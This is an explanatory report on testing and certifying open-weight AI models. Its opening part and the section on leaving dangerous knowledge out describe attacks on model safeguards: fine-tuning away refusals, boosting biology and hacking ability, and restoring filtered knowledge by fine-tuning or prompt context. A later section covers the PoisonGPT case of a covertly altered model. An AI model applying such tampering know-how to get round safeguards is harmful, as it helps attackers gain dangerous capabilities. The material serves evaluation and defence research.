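OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, a level defined in the company's internal safety rules. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues played an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods.

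They first made a version that almost never refused and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at breaking into computers and at biology with the help of a web browser. They compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below High.

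In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, in which the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open model, though on most tests an existing open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

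In cybersecurity, extra training on 264 hacking puzzles hardly helped. The improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the poor results mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

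OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rival models, which would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study is more likely to overstate than to understate what gpt-oss added. But the study also used limited training data and simple software around the model, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

Outsiders had a small part in the study. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise.

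One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the thresholds. A certifier would need to publish its thresholds before testing, run the attacks itself or watch them closely, and be free to report a failure.

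### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of them, a program first searched the training text for terms connected with biological threats. The strictest version dropped every document with at least two such terms, which made up about 8% of the main training text. In another version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

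O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing at random among four answers should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46%. A model could therefore score well above chance without having learned the material, so the researchers removed every item that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868 items.

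The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered one, but did as well on unrelated subjects. They remained resistant to learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those added safeguards.

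The filtering failed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

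It is unclear how much this failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right passage could also read it without a model's help. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers, and Casper and colleagues think models that know more about a subject may have the same advantage. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a model's lack of knowledge would provide some protection even if it had a web browser.

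The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which costs roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data, and the expertise to assemble them, may be the real obstacle for an attacker. But if someone publishes such a dataset, everyone else can use it for free.

OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It trained gpt-oss on about half as much of several kinds of biology text as its closed model o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the text may not be enough. Casper and colleagues think results depend on how a developer filters, and few developers publish the details. Filtering seems to work better for specialist facts than for general tendencies such as rudeness. It may suit cybersecurity poorly, because defenders need much of the same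 knowledge as attackers.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weaker than other open models of their size, so the same filter might not protect a frontier model. Filtering is also a method for developers who train base models. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot remove knowledge this way, but it can easily restore the knowledge that was filtered out, for instance by training on its own virology papers.

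### Two claims a certificate could make

A certifier who has run tamper tests could say that the safeguards resist a stated amount of effort, or that the model adds little danger even without them. For a model with filtered training data, a certificate of resistance might read:

> We tested the Example-7B file identified below from 1 to 26 March 2027. Our testers had the weights, 300 hours of skilled work, $40,000 for computing and $60,000 for data. They tried nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings each. No tampered version that kept at least 90% of the original's general knowledge score answered more than 30% of our 900 private virology questions correctly. Guessing gives 25%, and the comparison model, Example-7B-Unfiltered, scored 55%. We did not give the model reference texts or a web browser, so we make no claim about its abilities with them. This certificate expires on 31 March 2028,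 or earlier if we confirm a successful attack within this budget.

The computing budget is realistic for a model of this size. Testing nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings each takes 360 runs. At $100 a run, the cost of the long attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the total is $36,000.

The second kind of certificate concerns marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what is already available. It might read:

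> We tested the Example-27B file identified below from 4 January to 26 March 2027. We removed its refusals and trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, with a web browser, the software listed in the annex, $1 million for computing and $200,000 for data. We spent the same amount on each of three comparison models, the strongest open-weight models available on 1 January 2027. On all six tests in the annex, Example-27B scored at most 2 points above the best comparison model and stayed below the danger limits that we published in December 2026. We make no claim about other subjects or later tools. This certificate expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if we find that new tools take the model past a limit.

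The first claim, that a model will go on refusing harmful requests, is easier to understand, but few current models could meet it. The results in *TamperBench* suggest that it would fail at almost any serious tampering budget. A claim about missing knowledge has a better chance. The budget is also hard to choose. It has to match that of the best-equipped person who might tamper with the model and publish the result, since everyone else can then download it. METR notes that OpenAI's hypothetical attacker left out one such case, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then releases the new weights.

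The second claim doesn't rely on safeguards, so it suits more models, but it is expensive to test because the certifier has to treat the comparison models the same way. A cheaper first round would often be enough. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a certifier could start with those two steps and run the full attack only if the scores came near a limit. The certifier also needs to test the comparison models only once for all the applicants in a given period.

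The comparison models for a fine-tuned model should include its base model, because an attacker could start from that instead. A fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals adds little danger if anyone can remove the base model's refusals for $200, but one that has learned virology from unpublished laboratory notes may add a lot.

### Why a claim about marginal risk ages

A certified model file can become more dangerous without changing, so this claim may not become safer with time, even though stronger models keep appearing and the certified one adds less and less. If gpt-oss failed at hacking partly because it managed its time badly and used tools clumsily, better software around the model might fix some of that. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised abilities, so a model that tested below a danger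 limit could exceed it months later.

The comparison goes out of date too. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the leading open models of mid-2025. Amazon (2026) compared its open-weight model Ergo, introduced in December 2026, with open models including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4. The finding that gpt-oss is hardly more dangerous than other open models therefore refers to models that have since been replaced. If a certifier includes closed models in the comparison, their developers may later improve the filters or withdraw the models, and the open model then gives an attacker a greater advantage over the closed alternatives than it did on the day of the test.

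Small increases in risk can add up across releases, as they can across successive updates to a certified model. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the best existing open model, every developer passes while the danger keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, criticises OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target", set by a company's internal rules without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Under a purely marginal rule, such releases would raise the baseline and make the next developer's test easier, which is why the sample certificate includes fixed danger limits. A certifier could also exclude from the comparison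 any model released without a tamper test, but it would then be ignoring a danger that already exists.

### Is this unfair to open models?

Evaluators usually test a closed model with its refusals, filters and account monitoring in place. Testing an open model without them looks like a stricter standard, and a certifier could reject an open model while approving a more capable closed one. Closed models can also be tampered with. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

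A certifier can apply the same rule to open-weight and closed models by testing each in the worst state that an attacker can realistically get it into. The developer of a closed model can detect abuse and cut off the customer, so the certifier should give some credit for the developer's filters and monitoring. If the developer sells fine-tuning, the certifier should test the model after hostile fine-tuning through that service.

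The rest of the objection can be met by judging open models on marginal risk, the risk they add, because this can make the standard for them more lenient. An ability that looks alarming on its own may add little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, including from closed models. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in their biology tests with a version of o3 that does not refuse. This version represented the most help an attacker could get from o3 by using clever prompts or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

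The public can't use that version of o3, however, so real attackers probably get less from the closed model, and the comparison may understate how much an open model adds. Test scores also leave out the advantage of working in private. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. A company that hosts a closed model might notice a customer making hundreds of attempts at a break-in, but nobody monitors someone who runs gpt-oss at home.

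## Deciding who may certify and who pays

A serious tamper test can take hundreds of hours of skilled work and $100,000 for computing and data. Somebody has to employ the testers, check that they are competent and pay them. If the developer pays, as manufacturers usually do for other products, the certifier has a reason to be lenient.

### What accreditation checks

An accreditation body assesses a certifier or laboratory against a standard for its type of work. Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, publish these standards jointly.

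| Standard | Whom it governs | What it requires | Ready for AI models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS | Impartial decisions, competent assessors, repeat visits | Yes, if the body can find assessors who understand AI testing |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Validated methods, stated uncertainty, full records | Partly: most safety tests lack an agreed method |
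| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A decision by someone who did not do the testing, and no consulting for applicants | Partly: it needs a detailed scheme for model files |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competent, impartial auditors and regular audits | Only for organisations |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Knowledge of AI, in addition to 17021-1 | Only for organisations, since 2025 |

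The last two standards are the easiest to use today, because ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors definite requirements to check. But that standard covers a company's procedures, so the most developed branch of AI accreditation does little to help someone choose a model file.

Accreditation covers a list of named tasks, called a scope. A laboratory accredited to measure electrical leakage can't claim that accreditation for a chatbot test. To add a test to its scope, a laboratory submits its procedure, and assessors visit to watch its staff carry it out. The accreditation body then makes regular checks and reassesses the laboratory at least every five years.

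A laboratory may use its own method if it first validates that method, usually on samples with known answers. Laboratories can validate searches for hidden behaviour on sets of test models such as Anthropic's AuditBench. Validating tests for dangerous abilities is much harder, because nobody has a set of models whose greatest possible ability is known.

Accredited laboratories also compare results by testing the same sample. This should be easier with models than with most products, because every laboratory can receive an identical copy. If one laboratory reports that a model fulfils 3% of harmful requests and another reports 9%, the test method is still too inconsistent to support a pass mark.

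### Who could do the job

The candidates have different weaknesses. The judgements in this table are rough, and individual organisations vary.

| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Capacity | Legal exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government institute | Strong on dangerous abilities | Can use secret information | Free of developers, less so of politics | Low | Often partly immune |
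| EU notified body | Strong on product rules, less on models | Legal right to documents | Applicant pays, state supervises | Already short | Liable and insured |
| Private auditor | Strong on records, mixed on testing | By contract | Applicant pays | Can grow with demand | Limited by contract |
| Non-profit evaluator | Often strong on testing | By agreement | Depends on its funders | Low | One large claim could close it |
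| Repository | Strong on automatic scans | Every file, rarely the training data | Hosts the models it would judge | Very high for scans | High if it vouches for its own listings |
| Community reviewers | From poor to excellent | Public files | Hard to check | Large but unreliable | Falls on individuals |

Open weights make evaluators less dependent on developers for access. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models while investigating an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on rented computers without asking the developer for anything. Someone still has to pay for the computers, but it doesn't have to be the company under investigation.

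EU notified bodies seem the obvious choice of certifier because governments already supervise them. A national authority checks each body and reports its designation to the European Commission and the other member states, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification*. The requirements for a body depend partly on which assessment procedure it carries out. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines these procedures.

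*Article 35* (European Commission, 2026) requires the Commission to give each notified body an identification number and keep a public list. Readers can check that list for the current number of bodies each country has designated for AI. In October 2025, an association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. The Commission has planned guidelines on the competence of notified bodies and how countries should designate them.

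Even a long list would not solve the problem for open-weight models. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices. They have no role in certifying general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. A notified body could certify a model file under a voluntary scheme, but its designation under the Act would not show that it was competent to do so.

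Dividing the work among the candidates seems better than giving it all to one. Government institutes can test for biological and cyber dangers, where secrecy matters, and build the reference models that other laboratories use to validate their methods. Private and non-profit laboratories can do the routine testing, and a separate certifier can decide whether to certify each model. Repositories can run cheap scans before anyone pays for a full test. Community reviewers are best at finding faults that the official testers missed, and a certifier could pay them for each confirmed fault.

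### Two certifiers that failed

TRUSTe, a US organisation, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. He checked about half a million of the most popular sites against TRUSTe's member list. To judge how each site behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs left a fresh email address in every form they found and counted the junk mail that arrived. The programs also installed the software that sites offered and scanned it for spyware.

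| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 1.7 per 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 3.8 per 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

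The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. This suggests that the complexity of TRUSTe members' sites, which could make them fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, is not the whole explanation. The membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006.

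TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. Edelman cites a report of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. From January 2003, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

In a reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that the rest had to make changes before getting the seal. It also said one of the four bad sites Edelman named was on its public list by mistake and had never been certified. TRUSTe had a fair point that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, since a site can send a lot of junk mail while following its privacy policy. (Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) But customers probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty, and the study measured things they cared about.

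The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. The settlement forbids TRUSTe from misleading people about either.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, or about 1%. This is weak evidence that the seal worked, because a random sample of 287 sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it was slow, issued few certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

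The second failure injured people. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved for sale in Europe. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. When French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had already received PIP implants.

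A French court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud, but the responsibility of the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was harder to settle. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but did have to act on signs that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found it negligent. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

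PIP showed inspectors one product and sold another. To guard against this, a model certifier should download the file from the page where the public gets it, without telling the developer when, and test that copy. It cannot check the training data this way, because only the developer has it.

### Adverse selection and the applicant's money

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's results to adverse selection, meaning that the least trustworthy companies were the keenest to get the badge. The same could easily happen with models, because an unknown uploader with something to hide would gain a lot from a certificate, while a well-known developer such as Alibaba gets millions of downloads without one.

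Suppose 10% of models are unsafe and their developers are three times as likely to apply. The unsafe share of applicants is then

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%.

If the certifier catches half the unsafe models and passes all the safe ones, the unsafe share of certified models is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.9), or about 14%. A certified model would then be more likely to be unsafe than a model chosen at random.

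If developers of unsafe models are k times as likely to apply as developers of safe ones, a certifier that passes every safe model must catch more than 1 − 1/k of the unsafe ones for a certified model to be more likely to be safe than an uncertified one. For k = 3 the threshold is two thirds, so the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built, which caught 56% of malicious models, would not be enough by itself. A certifier can also lower k by making the certificate useful to careful developers, for instance by persuading public buyers to ask for it.

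Certifiers are more likely to do weak checks when the applicant pays them. TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing when it refused one. Even a certifier that charges the same fee either way may worry that a strict decision will send the customer to a rival next year.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence that changing these incentives helps. Certain factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment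 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered.

A scheme for certifying models could copy all of this. Developers would pay into a fund, the scheme would assign each developer a laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would retest perhaps one file in twenty.

### Government recognition of private certifiers

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state's attorney general to approve private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that applicants would audit their own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, also hoped to become a certifier. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the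 most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne much of the harm from its mistakes.

Legislators first weakened the defence to a presumption of reasonable care that an injured person could rebut. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a committee held the bill back in May 2025, and it returned in January 2026. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the revived bill dropped the presumption and proposed a state AI safety commission, which later amendments removed. Even after those changes, the software industry group BSA called a state-specific framework "premature". The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

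GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the final law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for recognising "independent verification organizations". These bodies may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive.

The ban on fees that depend on results is sensible, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient verifier or rewarding one with repeat business. The law also defines audits of a company's internal controls and whether they are adequate to comply with state law, but it creates no certificate for a model.

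CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that a companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from this work. The public will be able to report misconduct. In 2025, the state agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

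Illinois went further in July 2026, requiring developers of the most advanced models to pay for a yearly outside audit from January 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with undemanding standards could pass more easily. Connecticut has ordered a trial of third-party verification (UConn, *2026 Legislative Session Summary*, 2026), and Virginia has commissioned a study of licensing verifiers (Virginia General Assembly, *CHAPTER 426*).

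The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the federal government license verifiers. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties for catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* last listed the bill as still in committee.

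The bill deals with lenient verifiers more directly than California does. Under the text from Trahan's office, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risks. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. IAPP reported that an earlier draft would have protected verifiers from some lawsuits. Small non-profits may need some protection to take part, but it should not cover negligence, because verifiers would then have less reason to be careful.

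Supporters of private verifiers have to explain why the government shouldn't do the testing itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* answers that the tests don't exist yet, and Trahan's office has argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. The lack of tests is a good reason to have several groups inventing them, but it also means that the government would have to license verifiers largely on their plans and staff, since it couldn't check them against an agreed method. Two licensed verifiers might then reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

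These laws also do not cover most of the open-weight ecosystem. The FRONTIER Act applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 140 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. It does count publishing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model would neither have to hire a verifier nor get any help paying for one.

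### The volunteer who cannot pay

If only paying applicants can get certificates, buyers may start to treat volunteers' models as unsafe when they are merely untested. But a scheme that tests every model for free would soon have a very long queue, since people upload about 2,500 models a day to Hugging Face. It would also let attackers practice getting harmful models past the tests as often as they like, at no charge.

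The prices below are invented to give a rough idea of the total cost. Automatically testing the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads would cost $2.2 million at $50 each. Human reviews of 1,000 of them at $2,000 each would add $2 million, and tamper tests of 20 important base models at $150,000 each would add $3 million. The total, $7.2 million, is within the range that California expected to spend each year on a register of auditors. Retesting changed files would add to the total.

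Public funding would suit the tamper tests best. Everybody benefits from knowing whether a popular base model is dangerous, including people who never use it, and a developer should not be able to avoid the test by refusing to pay. But a government can cut the budget or press an institute to be lenient with domestic companies.

Companies that make money from open-weight models could pay for much of the rest. A fee for using a certified file would be hard to collect, because anyone can download the file and read the certificate. Adding a charge to certificates for complete systems would be easier, since a hospital supplier or bank might buy such a certificate anyway. Part of that charge could pay for testing the volunteer's model inside the system.

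Pooled testing works when several companies already depend on the same model file. If 50 of them share a $100,000 test, each pays $2,000, less than many would spend checking the model themselves. Others can use the result without contributing, so the pool may have to offer its members something extra, such as a vote on which model to test next.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with software in them, lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other third parties can have free and open-source software checked against some or all of the law's security requirements. According to the law's preamble, companies that build the software into their products, and public administrations, should be able to start or finance these checks, so volunteer developers don't have to arrange and pay for them themselves.

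The law allows the Commission to create such programmes but does not require it to. Its requirements concern cybersecurity, so a check against them would not show whether a model refuses harmful requests. Its definition of open-source software depends on openly shared source code, which may exclude models published only as weights. Certifiers may also be scarce. The law asks EU countries to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 for its other assessments, which are compulsory, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IV*.

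Letting someone else pay suits open weights especially well. A town council that wants to use a volunteer's translation model could sponsor the test, and the scheme could still choose the laboratory by lot. The volunteer would only have to answer questions about the training data. If the volunteer didn't reply, the certificate could report the test results but would have to state that nobody had inspected the data.

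## Proving which model a file contains and where it came from

A town council that relies on a certificate needs to know that the file on its computer is the one the laboratory tested. The model's name doesn't prove this. In its 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, which Millet recounts in *AICert v1.0*, the start-up Mithril Security altered an open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change.

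The council might ask whether it has the certified file, who published the file, and how the publisher made it. It would need a different tool to answer each question.

| Question | Tool | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this the certified file? | Hash | Who published it |
| Who published it? | Digital signature | Whether the publisher was honest and careful |
| How did the publisher make it? | Training record signed by a security chip, or a mathematical proof | Whether the training data were safe |
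| Which model does it come from, if the publisher won't tell? | Comparison of weights or answers | What else the publisher changed |

### Hashing and signing a model

Suppose a developer releases Example-27B as twelve weight files and five small files that hold the settings, the vocabulary and the template for formatting a conversation. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing such a bundle as a unit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

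A program first computes a hash of every file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes about half of them. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible hashes, so nobody can realistically make a different file with the same hash.

The program then writes a manifest, which lists each file's path beside its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Because the manifest includes the small files, the check also fails if someone adds a harmful instruction to the conversation template without changing the weights.

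Next, the developer signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, one common method, the public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a number d. If h is the manifest's hash, the signature s is the remainder after dividing hᵈ by n, written hᵈ mod n. To check it, the user computes sᵉ mod n, which should equal h. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 2 gives

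s = 2⁷ mod 33 = 128 mod 33 = 29,

and the check gives 29³ mod 33 = 24,389 mod 33 = 2. If someone alters a weight, the hash is no longer 2 and the check fails. Forging a new signature would take d, and nobody knows a practical way to work out d from a real public key, in which n has more than 600 digits.

The user still has to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that links a temporary key to an identity, such as an email address, after the signer logs in. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. A rogue employee could still sign a bad model in the company's name, but the company could find the entry if somebody watches the log.

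The council's computer then hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, checks the signature and confirms that the signature is in the log. The council also has to enter the signer's expected identity. For Granite 4.2 and earlier models, for example, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. A stranger can validly sign an altered copy under another address, so a model's safety certificate should give the signer's identity as well as the manifest's hash.

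### Who signs models so far

Few repositories had adopted signing by late 2026. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, but in November 2026 it still called the feature experimental and warned of changes that might break users' checks. It has already made one such change by having users verify a conventional company certificate instead of a Sigstore identity from Granite 5.0 onward.

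Kaggle, Google's model repository, has gone furthest in making signing effortless. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. In a July interview, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, named NVIDIA and Kaggle as adopters but did not name Hugging Face.

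Most users will never run a check by hand, so automatic checks matter more than the number of signed models. Google (2025) planned to build the signing software into the frameworks that load models. In the interview, Maruseac still described checks in PyTorch, the most popular framework, as future work. He also invited volunteers to add them to tools like Ollama, which downloads a model the first time someone runs it.

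### A valid signature on a harmful model

A signature links a name to a set of files, whatever they contain. Someone who removes a model's refusals can sign the result, and the signature would still correctly identify the uploader. On a repository that signs uploads automatically, this takes no extra effort.

A careful company can also sign a bad model by mistake. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training run by tampering with a saved copy of the weights. The run then restarted from that copy. If the company had hashed and signed the model after training, every later check would have passed.

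OpenSSF's working group wants the next major version to carry other signed statements, such as a test score or the fact that model B is a compressed version of model A. Maruseac describes one draft that puts each statement on its own line, and points out that somebody could delete a line. A publisher could remove a bad test result this way, so the user would need a complete list of statements from somewhere else, such as a public register.

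### Recording how a model was made

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains why a certifier can rarely check a developer's account of its training by repeating the training. Retraining a large model is expensive, and even the same code and data can produce different weights. Somebody therefore has to make a trustworthy record during training.

AICert, a tool that Mithril Security built with the Future of Life Institute, uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, which most servers already have. When the server starts, the chip records hashes of the server's basic software, so that later tampering shows. It then records hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and signs the record with a key that outsiders cannot extract. A certifier who receives the data can hash them and compare the result with the record. If the developer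 has handed over a cleaned-up version, the hashes will not match.

Millet goes too far in claiming that AICert lets a company prove it used no copyrighted or biased data. AICert records which data were used, but somebody still has to inspect them. It also covers only fine-tuning, so the base model's training data remain unknown. In July 2024, Aguirre and Millet listed further limits: the tool ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, accepted only public data, couldn't detect poisoned data and had not had an outside audit. They gave no figure for how much it slows training. The user has to trust the chip and probably the cloud company too, because the tool relies on a virtual version of the chip.

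### Tying a test result to a model

Similar hardware can show that a test score belongs to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test program and test questions. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.

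Open weights don't need to be hidden, but a certifier may want to keep its test questions secret. The enclave lets it do so and still prove that it ran the same test on every applicant, although this doesn't prove that the questions were good.

The researchers tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model that they compressed to 4 bits per weight to make it fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests.

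| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics card, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics card. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the comparison between the ordinary processor and the graphics card.) At 200 tokens an answer, the 39,600 answers in the earlier SORRY-Bench example would cost about $460 in the enclave instead of $10. A certifier could afford that, but the answers would take 50 days instead of 11 hours.

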